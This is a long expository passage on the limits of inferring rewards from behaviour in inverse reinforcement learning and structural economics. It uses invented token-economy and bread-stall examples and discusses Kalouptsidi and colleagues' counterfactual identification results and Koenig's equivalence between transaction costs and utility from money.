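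This bears on whether a modeller puts money in the dynamics or in the reward, though that is an inference, since neither literature discusses the question. The reluctant worker wants tokens only because the baker accepts them, so their value comes entirely from the dynamics. The willing worker's reward already includes some of that value: earning a token adds 4.5 and parting with one subtracts 5, as if he liked money for its own sake. While the token system keeps running, the worker's behaviour cannot show which description is right.

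A modeller can move the token's usefulness entirely into the reward. A worker with no foresight (a discount factor of 0) produces the same percentages if his reward is 3.15 higher for working than for resting and 3.85 higher for buying than for holding. Aguirregabiria, Collard-Wexler and Ryan (2021), in *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization*, explain that, without further restrictions, a model can fit the data equally well with any discount factor between 0 and 1. The remedy they describe is to find something that affects future payoffs but not present ones. Chevalier and Goolsbee (2009) used the resale price of textbooks, which doesn't affect how useful a book is this term but matters to a student who plans to sell it. They found strong evidence that students look ahead.

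The discount factor also has to stay the same when the reward is used later, because the additions cancel only at the discount factor in the shaping formula. At a discount factor of 0.2, the willing worker would keep working, but the reluctant worker would rest, because a loaf tomorrow is worth only 2 today and working subtracts 3.

### What the percentages do settle

This ambiguity does little harm as long as the rules and the discount factor do not change. Skalse and Abate show that if people choose by the softmax rule, every reward that fits their behaviour ranks all policies in the same order. A planner recommending a routine to the worker within the existing token system would therefore give the same advice under either description.

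Noise in the worker's choices helps to identify his reward. A perfect optimiser always works and always buys, so his behaviour fits a reward that values bread at 10 as well as one that values it at 1,000. The softmax worker sometimes keeps his token, and how often he does so reveals how much better buying is, measured in units of noise. Skalse and Abate prove that, except in trivial environments, perfectly optimal behaviour does not determine the full ranking of policies, only which ones are best.

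That extra information is only as reliable as the assumption about noise. Not knowing how rational a person is creates a further ambiguity. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Mindermann and Armstrong, 2018) points out that observing the person in more environments does not necessarily remove it.

### Outcomes that the rules exclude

S'-redistribution, the other change that behaviour can't detect, concerns rewards that depend on what happens after an action. The agent chooses before the outcome is known, so only the average reward over possible outcomes can influence the choice. Anything that preserves the average leaves behaviour alone:

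$$\sum_{s'} p(s'|s,a)\,r'(s,a,s') = \sum_{s'} p(s'|s,a)\,r(s,a,s')$$

Suppose the modeller knows that half of all thefts from the bread stall end in a fine, but no longer knows how much a fine hurts. Taking a loaf can end with or without a fine, and the table shows the different rewards that three invented shoppers assign to these two outcomes.

| Shopper | Taking, caught | Taking, not caught | Average | Takes bread without enforcement |
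|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fears the fine | −3 | 5 | 1 | 87.6% |
| Dislikes taking | 1 | 1 | 1 | 11.4% |
| Enjoys being caught | 5 | −3 | 1 | 0.2% |

All three shoppers take bread on 11.4% of visits while enforcement lasts. The modeller now knows the chance of being caught but no longer assumes how much each shopper minds the fine, so he still can't tell the shopper who fears the fine from the one who dislikes taking bread. He can rule out the shopper who enjoys being caught only from general knowledge of people, because the records fit her equally well.

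If everyone who takes bread is caught, the probability of getting away with it is 0, so the reward for getting away with it drops out of the average and could be any number. Skalse and colleagues note that S'-redistribution lets rewards vary arbitrarily on impossible transitions, meaning those to next states that an action can never lead to under the given dynamics. Here the institution makes the transition impossible. Behaviour under a perfectly enforced property rule therefore gives no evidence about what people would do if they could break the rule unnoticed, even if they go on taking loaves and paying the fines. This differs from the shortage of recorded thefts at an honest stall, which a long enough record would fix if people choose by the softmax rule.

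Some transitions are also impossible in the token economy. While the rules hold, nobody works without receiving a token, receives one while resting, or leaves the bakery with both the bread and the token. Behaviour therefore determines the reward for paid work, up to the token's potential, but does not constrain the rewards for unpaid work, handouts or free bread. Asking people to compare sequences of events, as developers of AI systems often do, removes the ambiguity from potential shaping if the comparisons are flexible enough. But Skalse and colleagues show that comparisons restricted to possible sequences still do not constrain the rewards for impossible transitions.

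They generalise this result to changed dynamics. Given any reward that fits the old behaviour, and any numbers assigned to the state–action pairs whose consequences are about to change, another reward fits the old behaviour equally well and has those numbers as its averages under the new dynamics. For each such pair, the rewards must satisfy two equations, one fixing their average under the old probabilities and one fixing it under the new. Two different probability distributions are linearly independent, so the equations always have a solution.

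Skalse and Abate show that a small change in the dynamics can cause a large error in the inferred reward. Their example is an agent on a slippery grid. When it tries to go right, it moves right, up and right, or down and right with equal probability, and the other directions work in the same way. They construct two rewards, each giving an average of 1 for going right and −1 for going left. On a grid that isn't slippery, one of them rewards going right and the other rewards going left. Even if the dynamics change in only one state, two rewards that fit the old behaviour can be as far apart as their measure of distance allows.

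These worst-case results show that some of the rewards that fit the behaviour are misleading, but an algorithm wouldn't necessarily choose one of them. A modeller who assumes that fines lower everyone's reward by the same amount has already excluded most of them. But that assumption also determines what the model predicts will happen when enforcement ends.

### When work stops earning tokens

If the mint closes, work no longer earns a token. A worker without a token then chooses between working for nothing and resting. Resting is best for the reluctant worker, since working every day would have a value of −30.

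For the willing worker, the answer depends on how the modeller stored the reward. If the file has one entry for each state and action, it contains "no token, work: 1.5". That entry doesn't depend on the worker receiving a token, so it still applies after the mint has closed. Working is worth 1.5 a day and resting 0, so a planner using this reward would have him work forever, for a total discounted value of 15.

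If the file has one entry for each full transition, the modeller can apply the shaping formula to the new outcome as well. Working and getting a token has a reward of 1.5, because the token adds 4.5 of potential. Working without getting one has a reward of −3 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = −3, so the worker rests, as his reluctant counterpart does.

A state–action entry combines the burden of work with the benefit of being paid, which causes no trouble as long as the two always occur together. Storing the full transition instead keeps them separate, so the 4.5 disappears when the token does.

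But the −3 for unpaid work came from the formula and the original reward, and someone who has only the behaviour has neither. Unpaid work never happens in the records, so an algorithm that fits a reward to each transition separately could leave the entry at its starting value or extrapolate from similar entries. The table shows the willing worker's behaviour with each of the three values: −3, the starting value and the extrapolated one.

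| How the modeller stores the reward | Entry for unpaid work | Best action after the mint closes |
|---|---|---|
| By state and action | 1.5 | Work |
| By full transition, using the shaping formula | −3 | Rest |
| By full transition, using behaviour alone | Any number | Undetermined |

Storing the reward by state and action rules out S'-redistribution, since the reward can no longer vary with the outcome. Skalse and colleagues note that this reduces the ambiguity but also assumes that the person doesn't care about the outcome beyond what it leads to, which may be false. Potential shaping is still possible, however. Skalse and colleagues show that every potential remains available in a deterministic world such as the token economy, where the action determines the next state. Skalse and Abate extend this to worlds with chance, where the expected potential of the next state replaces the actual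 one.

A modeller who expects the rules to change would do better to store the reward by full transition, fill in by hand the entries that the present rules make impossible, and label them as assumptions. In the worker's case, the modeller would write down what unpaid work would be worth to him. That value may well be wrong, but readers can see it and dispute it. The 1.5 in the state–action file rests on the same kind of assumption but looks like an estimate.

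### Rewards that depend only on the state

Some IRL researchers also remove the action from the reward. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) calls a learned reward "disentangled" if it leads to the same optimal behaviour as the true reward under every dynamics in some set, which is the property needed when a law changes. It concludes that removing unwanted shaping requires a learned reward that depends only on the current state. Its method, AIRL, trains a discriminator to tell an expert's actions from those of a learned policy. As *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains, the discriminator has two learned parts, a reward and a shaping term of the form $\beta h(s') - h(s)$. The shaping term is meant to absorb any potential, so that the modeller can discard it and keep the reward. If the true and learned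 rewards both depend only on the state, AIRL recovers the true reward up to a constant. *f-IRL* (2020) reports the same guarantee for a method that doesn't need a separate shaping term.

The restriction suits a robot that has to reach a place, but it fits the token economy badly. With only two states, "token" and "no token", a state-only reward can't explain why the worker both works and buys, because working would mean he prefers having a token and buying would mean he prefers not having one.

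The modeller can get round this by adding states for "at work" and "eating", with rewards of −3 and 10, alongside "at home with a token" and "at home without one", with rewards of 0 each. But the behaviour still fits a willing worker. Being at work always leads to having a token, so the modeller can add the token's potential to the reward for being at work. Rewards of 1.5 for being at work, 5 for eating, −0.5 for being at home with a token and 0 for being at home without one produce exactly the same behaviour, but a worker with these rewards also stays at work when the mint closes.

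The 2017 paper's guarantee doesn't cover this case, because it also requires the dynamics to be "decomposable". Roughly, it must be possible to link any two states through earlier states that can lead to both. In the token economy, no state offers a choice between having a token and having none. If the worker could also throw a token away, with no other penalty, how rarely he did so would show what having one was worth to him, and the potential would no longer be arbitrary. (The four-state economy and its remedy are constructed examples, and the results follow from the shaping formula.) Whether state-only storage works therefore depends on which choices the institution allows, and an institution that ties work firmly to pay removes the choice needed here.

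### Restrictions from outside the data

Economists usually settle the matter by assuming that one action has a payoff of zero in every state. In the token economy, this makes resting and holding both worth 0, which selects the reluctant worker. Aguirregabiria and colleagues warn that such a normalisation is harmless in static models but not in dynamic ones, where the effect of changing the transition probabilities depends on the true level of the payoffs that the modeller set to zero. If the man likes his job and finds tokens a nuisance to carry, the normalised model wrongly predicts that he will stop working when the mint closes.

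Other restrictions also stipulate payoffs, but less visibly. Kalouptsidi and colleagues show that any set of assumptions strong enough to identify the payoffs is equivalent to stipulating the payoffs of a reference action. In their example, a firm decides each year whether to be in a market. Its behaviour depends on the fixed cost of operating, the cost of entry and the scrap value it receives on leaving, and the data can't separate these. If the modeller sets fixed costs to zero, staying in the market looks more profitable than it is, so the estimates of entry cost and scrap value have to rise to explain why firms don't enter and stay more often. Setting scrap value to zero instead makes the estimated entry cost too low, or even negative. Licence fees are part of the cost of entry, and the resale market for equipment affects scrap value, so the estimated burden of a licensing rule can depend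 on which of the three numbers the modeller set to zero.

Outside evidence can sometimes test the restriction. Scott (2013) modelled American farmers' decisions about whether to plant crops, and set some of the costs of switching land between uses to zero because there was little to guide the choice. Kalouptsidi and colleagues used farmland resale prices as a measure of $V$. Since $V$ was the only unknown in the equation for payoffs, they could then estimate the switching costs that Scott had assumed, and the data rejected his zeros. The test relies on its own assumptions about how the land market works, so that market has to be modelled correctly before its prices can provide evidence about the other institutions.

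A weaker restriction may be easier to defend. Aguirregabiria and Suzuki (2014) describe how assumptions about the signs of a firm's costs can bound all of them. In the token economy, if the payoff from resting stays at 0 and we assume only that the worker enjoys neither working nor holding tokens, the potential of a token must lie between 0 and 3.33. The payoff from work then lies between −3 and 0, and the payoff from bread between 6.67 and 10. These bounds exclude the willing worker. The payoffs are still not unique, but no reward in the range, stored by state and action, makes unpaid work better than rest.

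## Predicting behaviour after the rules change

Economists used to predict the effects of a policy from equations fitted to past behaviour, such as how much households spend at a given income. Robert Lucas objected to this practice in *Econometric Policy Evaluation: A Critique* (1976), and economists call his argument the Lucas critique. People decide how much to spend or invest partly based on the taxes, prices and interest rates they expect. When a government changes its policy, people change how they decide, so an equation that fitted their old behaviour may fail.

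In a Markov decision process, the fitted equation corresponds to the policy $\pi$, which depends on both the reward and the dynamics $p$. A new law changes $p$, and people respond with a new $\pi$. Many economists responded to Lucas by estimating things they expected to survive a change in economic policy, mainly preferences and technology, and recomputing behaviour from those. IRL takes the same approach when it separates reward from dynamics. But if the modeller's reward includes the effect of a rule, it is as vulnerable to the critique as the old equations were. (This is an inference; Lucas was not writing about IRL.) The mistake does not affect predictions as long as the rule stays in place.

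The modeller usually can't recover the reward exactly, because one action's payoff in each state can be set to any value and the other payoffs adjusted to fit the same behaviour. This doesn't matter for some predictions. A counterfactual is identified if every reward that fits behaviour under the old rules implies the same prediction for the new ones.

### Which changes have a single answer

According to Kalouptsidi and colleagues, earlier papers, including Aguirregabiria and Suzuki (2014) and Norets and Tang (2014), showed that the new behaviour is identified when a policy changes payoffs by adding amounts the modeller can specify in advance. This earlier work also showed that it generally isn't identified when the policy changes the transition probabilities. Kalouptsidi and colleagues add a test of identification that covers almost any change to the model.

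Suppose a reform leaves the list of actions and states alone, turns each payoff vector $r_a$ into $H_a r_a + g_a$, with $H_a$ and $g_a$ known, and changes the dynamics from $F_a$ to $\tilde F_a$. The old behaviour ties the payoffs together through $r_a = M_a r_J + b_a$, where $r_J$ holds the free payoffs. The new behaviour obeys a relation of the same form, with $\tilde M_a$ computed from the new dynamics and $\tilde b_a$ from the new choice probabilities. Substituting one into the other gives

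$$\tilde b_a = (H_a M_a - \tilde M_a H_J)\,r_J + H_a b_a + g_a - \tilde M_a g_J$$

The modeller knows every term on the right except $r_J$, so the prediction is the same for every reward that fits the observed behaviour if and only if $H_a M_a = \tilde M_a H_J$ for each action. A known addition to payoffs satisfies this condition, because each $H$ is the identity matrix and the dynamics don't change. If only the dynamics change, the condition becomes $M_a = \tilde M_a$, which rarely holds.

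In the token economy, the reluctant worker (−3 for work, 10 for bread) and the willing worker (1.5 for work, 5 for bread, −0.5 for holding a token) behave identically under the existing rules. The table gives the share of token-less days on which each would work after three invented reforms, with the reward stored by state and action.

| Reform | Reluctant worker | Willing worker |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.9% | 95.9% |
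| A levy that costs him 2 for each day worked | 88.8% | 88.8% |
| A measure that halves his payoff from work | 98.1% | 94.0% |
| The mint pays for only half of the days worked, at random | 72.6% | 92.9% |

The levy is a known addition to the reward, so the two predictions agree. Halving the payoff from work is meant to make work easier. It does for the reluctant worker, whose payoff rises from −3 to −1.5, but it also halves the willing worker's enjoyment. Unreliable pay changes the dynamics, and the two predictions differ by 20 percentage points.

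Kalouptsidi and colleagues explain the pattern through present values. Observed behaviour is enough to work out the difference in present value between always taking one action and always taking another. Always working and buying beats always resting and holding by 31.58 for a worker who starts without a token and by 38.42 for one who starts with a token, whether he is reluctant or willing. The levy lowers the first gap by 10.53 for both types, so the modeller doesn't need to know which type the worker is. With unreliable pay, that gap falls to 10.3 for the reluctant worker and 25.9 for the willing one, so the modeller has to choose between them to compute it.

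Many real policies add a known amount to the reward. Kalouptsidi and colleagues list a college tuition subsidy that Keane and Wolpin (1997) studied, and bonuses for teachers in rural India that depend on how many classes they attend (Duflo, Hanna and Ryan, 2012). The amount must be in the same units as the reward, so a fine in euros qualifies only if the modeller also knows how much the person values a euro.

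At the bread stall, ending enforcement is a known addition if the modeller knows that the chance of being caught is 0.5 and that the fine costs the shopper 8. It adds 4 to the value of taking, and every reward that fits her behaviour then gives the same prediction, provided the reward for taking doesn't depend on whether someone catches her. If the penalty is a year's ban from the shop, ending it changes what she can do on later visits, and the modeller is back with the harder problem. How a rule punishes people therefore affects how well anyone can predict its repeal. (The application to the stall is an inference.)

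Percentage changes rarely pass the test. At a minimum, the reform must multiply the payoffs of all the actions in a state by the same number, and usually the dynamics must satisfy further conditions. John Rust's 1987 study of bus engine replacement computed how often a manager would replace engines at different replacement costs. Kalouptsidi and colleagues show that, if the change in cost is treated as a percentage change, behaviour alone doesn't identify the answer. Rust obtained one by assuming that replacement costs the same at every mileage and that a new engine costs nothing to run.

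Economists also estimate what a regulation does by swapping payoffs between groups. Ryan (2012), for instance, replaced cement firms' entry costs from after the US Clean Air Act Amendments with those from before. This resembles modelling an institution as reward, since the regulation appears only as a different number in the firm's payoffs. In the single-agent models that Kalouptsidi and colleagues analyse, replacing one group's payoff for a single action with another group's gives an identified prediction only with further restrictions. Replacing the payoffs of every action gives an identified prediction if both groups face the same dynamics.

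A reform can also remove an action. The new behaviour is then identified as long as the consequences of the remaining actions don't change. Gilleskie (1998) used a model this way to predict what would happen if patients could not see a doctor in the first days of an illness. Behaviour after a reform that adds an action is harder to predict, because the new action's payoff has to be a weighted combination of payoffs that people already face, and its dynamics have to match that combination. A modeller can therefore often predict the effect of a new prohibition from earlier behaviour, but not the effect of lifting a prohibition from behaviour observed while it was in force.

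### Welfare

A government usually wants to know how people will respond to a reform and whether it will make them better off. Kalouptsidi and colleagues show that identifying behaviour is necessary but not sufficient for identifying the change in welfare.

Suppose the law lets the bread stall open on three days a week, and a reform allows six. Nothing the shopper does today affects whether the stall opens tomorrow, and she has no way to store bread or money from one day to the next. Her choices on open days stay the same, so her behaviour is identified. How much she gains depends on how an open day compares with a closed one. She never chooses between the two, so her choices contain no information about it. A modeller might assume that leaving an open stall empty-handed is just as good as a day when it is closed. But she may enjoy the quiet of a closed market square, in which case the gain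 is smaller. (The example is constructed.)

Behaviour depends on differences between the values of actions, but welfare can also change because of something that happens whatever the person does. Kalouptsidi and colleagues show that this is ruled out if the counterfactual behaviour is identified and the reform leaves the payoff and state transitions of some reference action unchanged. The welfare effect of known additions to payoffs is also identified, even when they change the payoff of every action.

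### When a parametric model helps

Applied economists usually restrict the form of payoffs. In a common specification, the state has one part that the agent's choices affect, such as whether a firm is in the market, and another that they don't, such as demand. The payoff is the sum of a measured return, such as revenue per acre, multiplied by a coefficient, and an amount that depends only on the action and the part of the state that the agent's choices affect, such as the cost of entering a market.

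If the market state takes at least three values and shifts expected returns enough, behaviour determines the coefficient on returns, but still not the fixed amounts. Kalouptsidi and colleagues prove that predictions about changes in returns or in the process for the market state, such as more volatile demand, are then identified. Most published studies that alter the dynamics do so by changing this process, so the negative result doesn't apply to them if their specification is right. Predictions about changes in the fixed amounts, or in the effects of a person's own actions, still need to pass a version of the original test.

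This suggests a division among economic institutions. The market price is a part of the state that a price-taker can't affect, so a modeller could predict her response to a scheme that steadies prices without knowing her fixed payoffs. The parametric model doesn't help much with rules that govern the consequences of a person's own actions, such as whether work earns a token or whether a buyer may resell what she bought. It also fails for prices if people care about them in ways the specification leaves out, such as by resenting a price they consider unfair.

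### A subsidy for firms that enter a market

Kalouptsidi and colleagues use a numerical version of their market entry example to show how large the errors can be. Demand is high, medium or low. Entering costs 9, staying active has a fixed cost of 5.5, a firm that leaves receives a scrap value of 10, and the discount factor is 0.95. They computed the firm's behaviour and then, as an economist without cost data would, estimated its payoffs from that behaviour, once with the scrap value set to zero and once with the fixed cost set to zero. Both estimated models reproduce the behaviour exactly.

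They then cut the cost of entry by 10%. For the true firm, this is worth 0.9.

| | True firm | Scrap value set to 0 | Fixed cost set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry cost | 9 | −0.5 | 113.5 |
| Scrap value | 10 | 0 | 120 |
| Fixed cost | 5.5 | 6 | 0 |
| Enters when demand is low (73.0% before) | 80.3% | 72.5% | 99.8% |
| Stays when demand is medium (80.9% before) | 69.6% | 81.4% | 0.4% |
| Gain to a firm outside the market when demand is low | 5.5 | −0.3 | 89.8 |

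Under the true parameters, the subsidy makes the firm enter and exit more readily, because re-entry is cheaper. With the scrap value set to zero, the estimated entry cost is negative, so cutting it by 10% acts as a small tax and every prediction has the wrong sign. With the fixed cost set to zero, the subsidy is worth 11.35, and the firm repeatedly enters and exits the market to collect it.

The three columns are related by potential shaping. Giving "already in the market" a potential of 10 turns the true payoffs into those with no scrap value, and a potential of −110 turns them into those with no fixed cost. The paper doesn't use this language, but the numbers match. These two altered sets of payoffs are the entry-market equivalents of the reluctant and the willing worker.

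When Kalouptsidi and colleagues instead gave the firm a flat subsidy of 0.9, all three models predicted the same behaviour and the same gain. The predictions also matched when the researchers made each level of demand equally likely in every period, regardless of past demand. They differed again in a fourth experiment, which gave the firm the lower entry cost of a more profitable market. The true cost fell from 9 to 6, and the chance of staying in at medium demand dropped to 36.9%. The model without a scrap value predicted 66.7%, and the model without a fixed cost predicted zero.

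A ministry that plans to refund 10% of entry costs could avoid the problem by collecting invoices. Once the ministry knows from the invoices that the refund is 0.9, the modeller can add that amount without estimating the entry cost from behaviour. This works only if the invoices include every cost that the refund covers.

### American farmland and a tax on fertiliser

The same paper applies the theory to real data, using Scott's model of crop planting. The researchers combined annual land-use records with data on land sales, soil, terrain and agricultural costs. The data cover 515 US counties from 2010 to 2013, and start in 2008 for 132 of them. About 15% of the land was in crops, and fields in crops stayed in crops about 85% of the time. Between 27% and 43% of fields that had been out of crops for one year went back to crops, depending on the year, compared with only 1.6% of fields that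 had been out for two years.

Scott had set the fixed payoff of not planting to zero, whatever the field's history. A joint test based on resale prices rejected these zeros. Resale prices can stand in for $V$, the missing term in the payoff equation, because a field's price should equal the value of owning it if many similar buyers compete for it.

| Average payoff, dollars per acre | Zeros assumed | Resale prices used |
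|---|---|---|
| Planting, after crops last year | −722 | −1,229 |
| Planting, after one year without crops | −2,584 | −1,119 |
| Planting, after two or more years without | −5,071 | −4,530 |
| Not planting, after crops last year | 0 | −2,380 |
| Not planting, after one year without | 0 | 470 |
| Not planting, after two or more years without | 0 | −455 |

The largest departure from zero is the $2,380 cost of taking a field out of crops, with a 95% confidence interval from $1,900 to $4,050. Kalouptsidi and colleagues find this reasonable, because the land often has to be prepared for pasture or hay. The zeros had also distorted the other estimates. Under them, the estimated cost of planting a field rises by $1,862 an acre after a fallow year, although farmers leave land fallow to restore the soil. With resale prices, a fallow year saves about $110.

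The researchers used both versions to make two predictions. One was how much cropland would grow in the long run if crop returns rose permanently by 10%. Both versions gave an elasticity of 0.57, meaning an increase of between 5% and 6%. Behaviour identifies the coefficient on returns, so the assumption about fixed payoffs doesn't affect this prediction.

The other question was how a fertiliser tax would affect the amount of cropland. Farmers who plant the same field every year need more fertiliser than those who let it rest, so the researchers modelled the tax as an extra cost of replanting, equal to a tenth of what a fallow year saves. The version with resale prices predicted that cropland would fall by 16%, while the version with zeros predicted that it would rise by 32%. In the version with zeros, the saving from a fallow year is negative, so the "tax" is a subsidy of about $186 an acre.

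The direction of these results is more convincing than their size. Using the average estimates, the tax in the resale-price version is only $11 an acre, so a fall of 16% presumably reflects fields where resting the soil saves much more than average. The paper's printed formula for the tax also has the opposite sign from the one its description and results require.

Kalouptsidi and colleagues use the simplest model of the land market, though they checked that the fields sold resembled other fields and that sales didn't tend to change land use. A land price also includes what buyers expect of future subsidies and taxes. If buyers expect a subsidy to end but the modeller's dynamics assume it will continue, the price will be lower than the model can explain, and the difference will go into the estimated payoffs. (That last point is an inference.) The price of a property right, which seems to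 be outside evidence of what owners want, can therefore bring the effects of an institution back into the reward.

### When the model leaves the institution out

So far the modeller has known the true dynamics under the old rules. Suppose that she instead infers the reward with dynamics $\hat F_a$ that leave out an institution, while people act under the true $F_a$. If she settles the free payoffs so that $V$ is right, subtracting the true payoff equation from hers gives

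$$\hat r_a - r_a = \beta\,(F_a - \hat F_a)\,V$$

The estimated reward equals the true reward plus the discounted expected value of whatever the model omitted. At the bread stall, a modeller who leaves out the expected fine of 4 therefore estimates a reward for taking a loaf that is 4 too low, and attributes the difference to a dislike of stealing.

This reward predicts behaviour correctly as long as the modeller uses it with the model of the world that produced it. Suppose a colleague improves that model by adding the expected fine of 4 but keeps the learned reward. This counts the penalty twice, once as a fine and once as a dislike of theft. Taking a loaf is then worth 5 − 4 − 4 = −3, and the predicted rate of theft falls to 0.2%.

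| How the modeller learned the reward | Predicted theft, world model without the fine | Predicted theft, world model with the fine |
|---|---|---|
| With the fine in the model (dislike of 0) | 87.6% | 11.4% |
| Without the fine in the model (dislike of 4) | 11.4% | 0.2% |

The observed rate, 11.4%, appears only when the modeller uses the same dynamics for learning and prediction. She can therefore check for a mismatch before changing any rule by simulating the existing rules with the new world model and the old reward. If the simulated customers steal much less than the real ones, she has probably counted a penalty twice.

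Without the check, double counting could lead to bad policy. Suppose the town considers halving the chance of being caught, to save money. Under the double-counted model, taking is worth −1 and theft rises to only 1.7%, so the town seems able to save money with little extra theft. But the real shopper, who minds only the fine, would take bread on 48.8% of visits.

The double-counted reward can identify the best action correctly and still rank the others in the wrong order. Buying ranks first for both the real shopper and the model. But the real shopper prefers taking a loaf without paying to leaving empty-handed, by a margin of 1, while in the model she prefers leaving, by a margin of 3. If the till breaks and nobody can buy, she takes a loaf on 73% of visits, but the model predicts 5%.

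### Guarantees under wrong dynamics

Suppose a modeller infers a person's reward by assuming dynamics $p_1$, but the person acts under different dynamics $p_2$. Skalse and Abate prove that, however small the difference, there is no environment $p_3$ and no discount factor for which the modeller can be sure that the inferred reward has the same optimal policies as the true one. Their result applies to any behavioural model whose choices are unaffected by S'-redistribution, which includes perfect optimisers and people who follow the softmax rule.

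They also show that a small error in the dynamics can produce a large error in the reward. They measure the distance between rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that the rewards rank all policies in the same order. However close $p_1$ is to $p_2$, the modeller can't guarantee a distance below 0.5, at which two rewards are nearly unrelated. The same holds for a wrong discount factor if potential shaping doesn't affect choices and at least one action influences what happens next.

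The limit of 0.5 follows from considering two cases. If $p_3$ differs from $p_2$, two rewards produce identical behaviour under $p_2$ but are a distance of 1 apart in $p_3$. The modeller sees the same behaviour for both rewards and so makes the same estimate, which must be at least 0.5 away from one of them. If $p_3$ is the same as $p_2$, it differs from $p_1$, and some rewards that are far apart in $p_3$ are then interchangeable under the modeller's own assumptions.

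These are worst cases, and the theorem about dynamics applies only when rewards can depend on the outcome of an action. A modeller whose rewards depend only on the state and action can still double count, because the dislike of 4 at the stall is a reward of this kind.

Earlier work reached a more encouraging result in a narrower setting. Viano, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch*, studied a learner that observes an expert in one environment and acts in another. The two share a true reward, which depends only on the state. The learner looks for the most random policy that visits each state as often as the expert does. Viano and colleagues compare it with an ideal learner whose expert acted in the learner's own environment, and prove that the difference in performance is at most

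$$\frac{\beta\,|R|^{\max}}{(1-\beta)^2}\; d(p_L, p_E)$$

Here $|R|^{\max}$ is the largest absolute reward. For each state and action, add up the absolute differences between the learner's and the expert's transition probabilities; $d$ is the largest such sum. The loss is therefore limited when the error in the dynamics is small. This doesn't contradict Skalse and Abate, because Viano and colleagues assume that the reward depends only on the state, and they measure how well one policy performs in the learner's environment rather than whether the inferred reward ranks every policy correctly.

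The bound is often too loose to help when the model omits an institution. If the learner's model leaves out a fine that follows theft with probability $q$, then $d = 2q$. With a discount factor of 0.9 and rewards between −1 and 1, the bound is $180q$, but no two policies can differ by more than 20 in value, so the bound is uninformative once $q$ exceeds about 11%. If one theft in a hundred is fined, the bound is 1.8, which is informative. (These figures are an application of the formula, not results from the paper.) The guarantee also applies only to performance in the learner's own world, which here has no fines, and doesn't cover performance where fines are enforced.

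Viano and colleagues also propose a more cautious algorithm, which trains the learner against an adversary that controls part of the dynamics. They report that it performs more steadily than the standard method when the environments differ. To allow for a stall where half of all thieves pay a fine, the adversary would need to control the outcome of every action half the time, so the learner would also be preparing for many bad outcomes unrelated to fines.

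They also show that the matching problem may have no solution when the dynamics are wrong. If the records include customers who have been fined, but the simulated stall has no fines, no policy in the simulation reaches the state "fined". The algorithm can't match the records, so the modeller learns that something is missing. If everyone at the stall pays, that state doesn't appear in the records either, so the match succeeds and the modeller doesn't notice the omission.

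## How economists have modelled money and prices

Economists have often deliberately left out of their models what money does, or what else people could buy with it, and added a term to the utility function to stand for the missing part. They have argued about this practice for decades. The translations into dynamics and reward below are inferences.

### Why anyone holds money

A household can keep its savings in cash or in bonds, but only bonds pay interest. If the household wants only goods, it seems to have no reason to hold more cash than it needs for its next purchase.

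In 1967, Miguel Sidrauski published a growth model with money in the utility function. The household gets utility from its consumption and from its real balances, which are the amount its money would buy. This treats the institution of money as reward, because the household likes having money and the model includes no reason why.

William Baumol (1952) and James Tobin (1956) explained why people hold money by the cost of doing without it. In their models, a household is paid once a month, spends every day, and pays a fee each time it moves between bonds and cash. Holding more cash means paying fewer fees but earning less interest. Utility depends only on consumption, and money belongs to the dynamics, where it affects how much the household can buy.

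Robert Clower proposed in 1967 that people trade goods for money and money for goods, but not goods for goods. Models built on this idea represent the institution of money as a cash-in-advance constraint, under which a household can't make a purchase unless it already holds the cash. Robert Lucas and Nancy Stokey later applied the constraint only to some goods, called "cash goods", and let people buy other goods on credit.

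Koenig (1988), in *Investment and the Nominal Interest Rate*, shows how closely these models are related by describing each with a transaction cost $T(c,m)$, where $c$ is consumption and $m$ is real balances. In the Baumol–Tobin model, $T = kc/m$, where $k$ is the cost of one exchange between bonds and money. A cash-in-advance constraint is the extreme case in which the transaction cost is zero when $c \le m$ and infinite otherwise.

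### How a transaction cost becomes a taste for money

Let $x$ be the household's total spending, so that $x = c + T(c,m)$. If the transaction cost rises with consumption, $x$ and $m$ uniquely determine $c$. Koenig uses this to define a new utility function, $U(x,m) = u(c)$, which depends on total spending and money instead of consumption.

With the Baumol–Tobin cost and logarithmic utility, the steps are

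$$x = c + \frac{kc}{m} \quad\Rightarrow\quad c = \frac{xm}{m+k} \quad\Rightarrow\quad U(x,m) = \ln x + \ln m - \ln(m+k)$$

In an invented example, a household spends 10, holds 4 in cash, and faces a $k$ of 1. It consumes 8 and spends the other 2 on transaction costs. Someone who saw only the formula on the right would say that the household enjoys both spending and having money, when it wants only consumption.

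Economists usually credit the equivalence to Feenstra's *Functional equivalence between liquidity costs and the utility of money* (1986). It needs some conditions, which Koenig sets out for his version:

- Consuming more raises the transaction cost, and holding more money lowers it, but by less and less.
- Holding more money also lowers the cost of consuming a little more.
- When the household spends more at a given interest rate, it consumes more.
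- The utility function $u$ is curved enough to outweigh the increasing returns in making transactions. Without this, the household's problem may have no well-behaved solution.

These conditions mean that $U(x,m)$ is strictly concave and that a richer household wants both to spend more and to hold more money. The example satisfies all of them.

Under these conditions the two models predict the same response to a change in the interest rate. Suppose bonds pay 50% a period (a high rate that keeps the numbers round) and the household has 12 to cover its spending and the interest it gives up by holding cash. In the transaction-cost model, the household adds to its cash until one more unit would save as much in fees as it costs in interest, which happens when it holds 4. In the utility model, it adds to its cash until one more unit is worth half as much to it as one more unit of spending, which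 also happens at 4. If the interest rate falls to 10%, both models predict that the household will hold 10 and spend 11, which gives it a consumption of 10.

A central bank that only wants to know how interest rates affect the demand for money can use either the transaction-cost model or the utility model, but the utility model makes some results harder to understand. Koenig finds that when interest rates rise, a household may consume less but spend more in total, because it pays for more financial services. This is easy to follow in the transaction-cost model, but in the utility model it depends on whether having more money makes the household value extra spending less. Koenig calls the utility model notationally convenient but "not very intuitive", and does his analysis without it.

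The equivalence covers only total spending and money holdings, so an observer with access to bank statements could tell the two households apart by the fees.

### When paying becomes free

Suppose new payment technology gradually reduces $k$ to zero, with the interest rate still at 50% and the household's total still at 12. The table shows what the transaction-cost model predicts. The last column shows what the household would consume if it kept holding 4 and spending 10.

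| Cost of an exchange, $k$ | Money held | Interest given up | Transaction cost | Consumption | Consumption if it still holds 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 8 | 8 |
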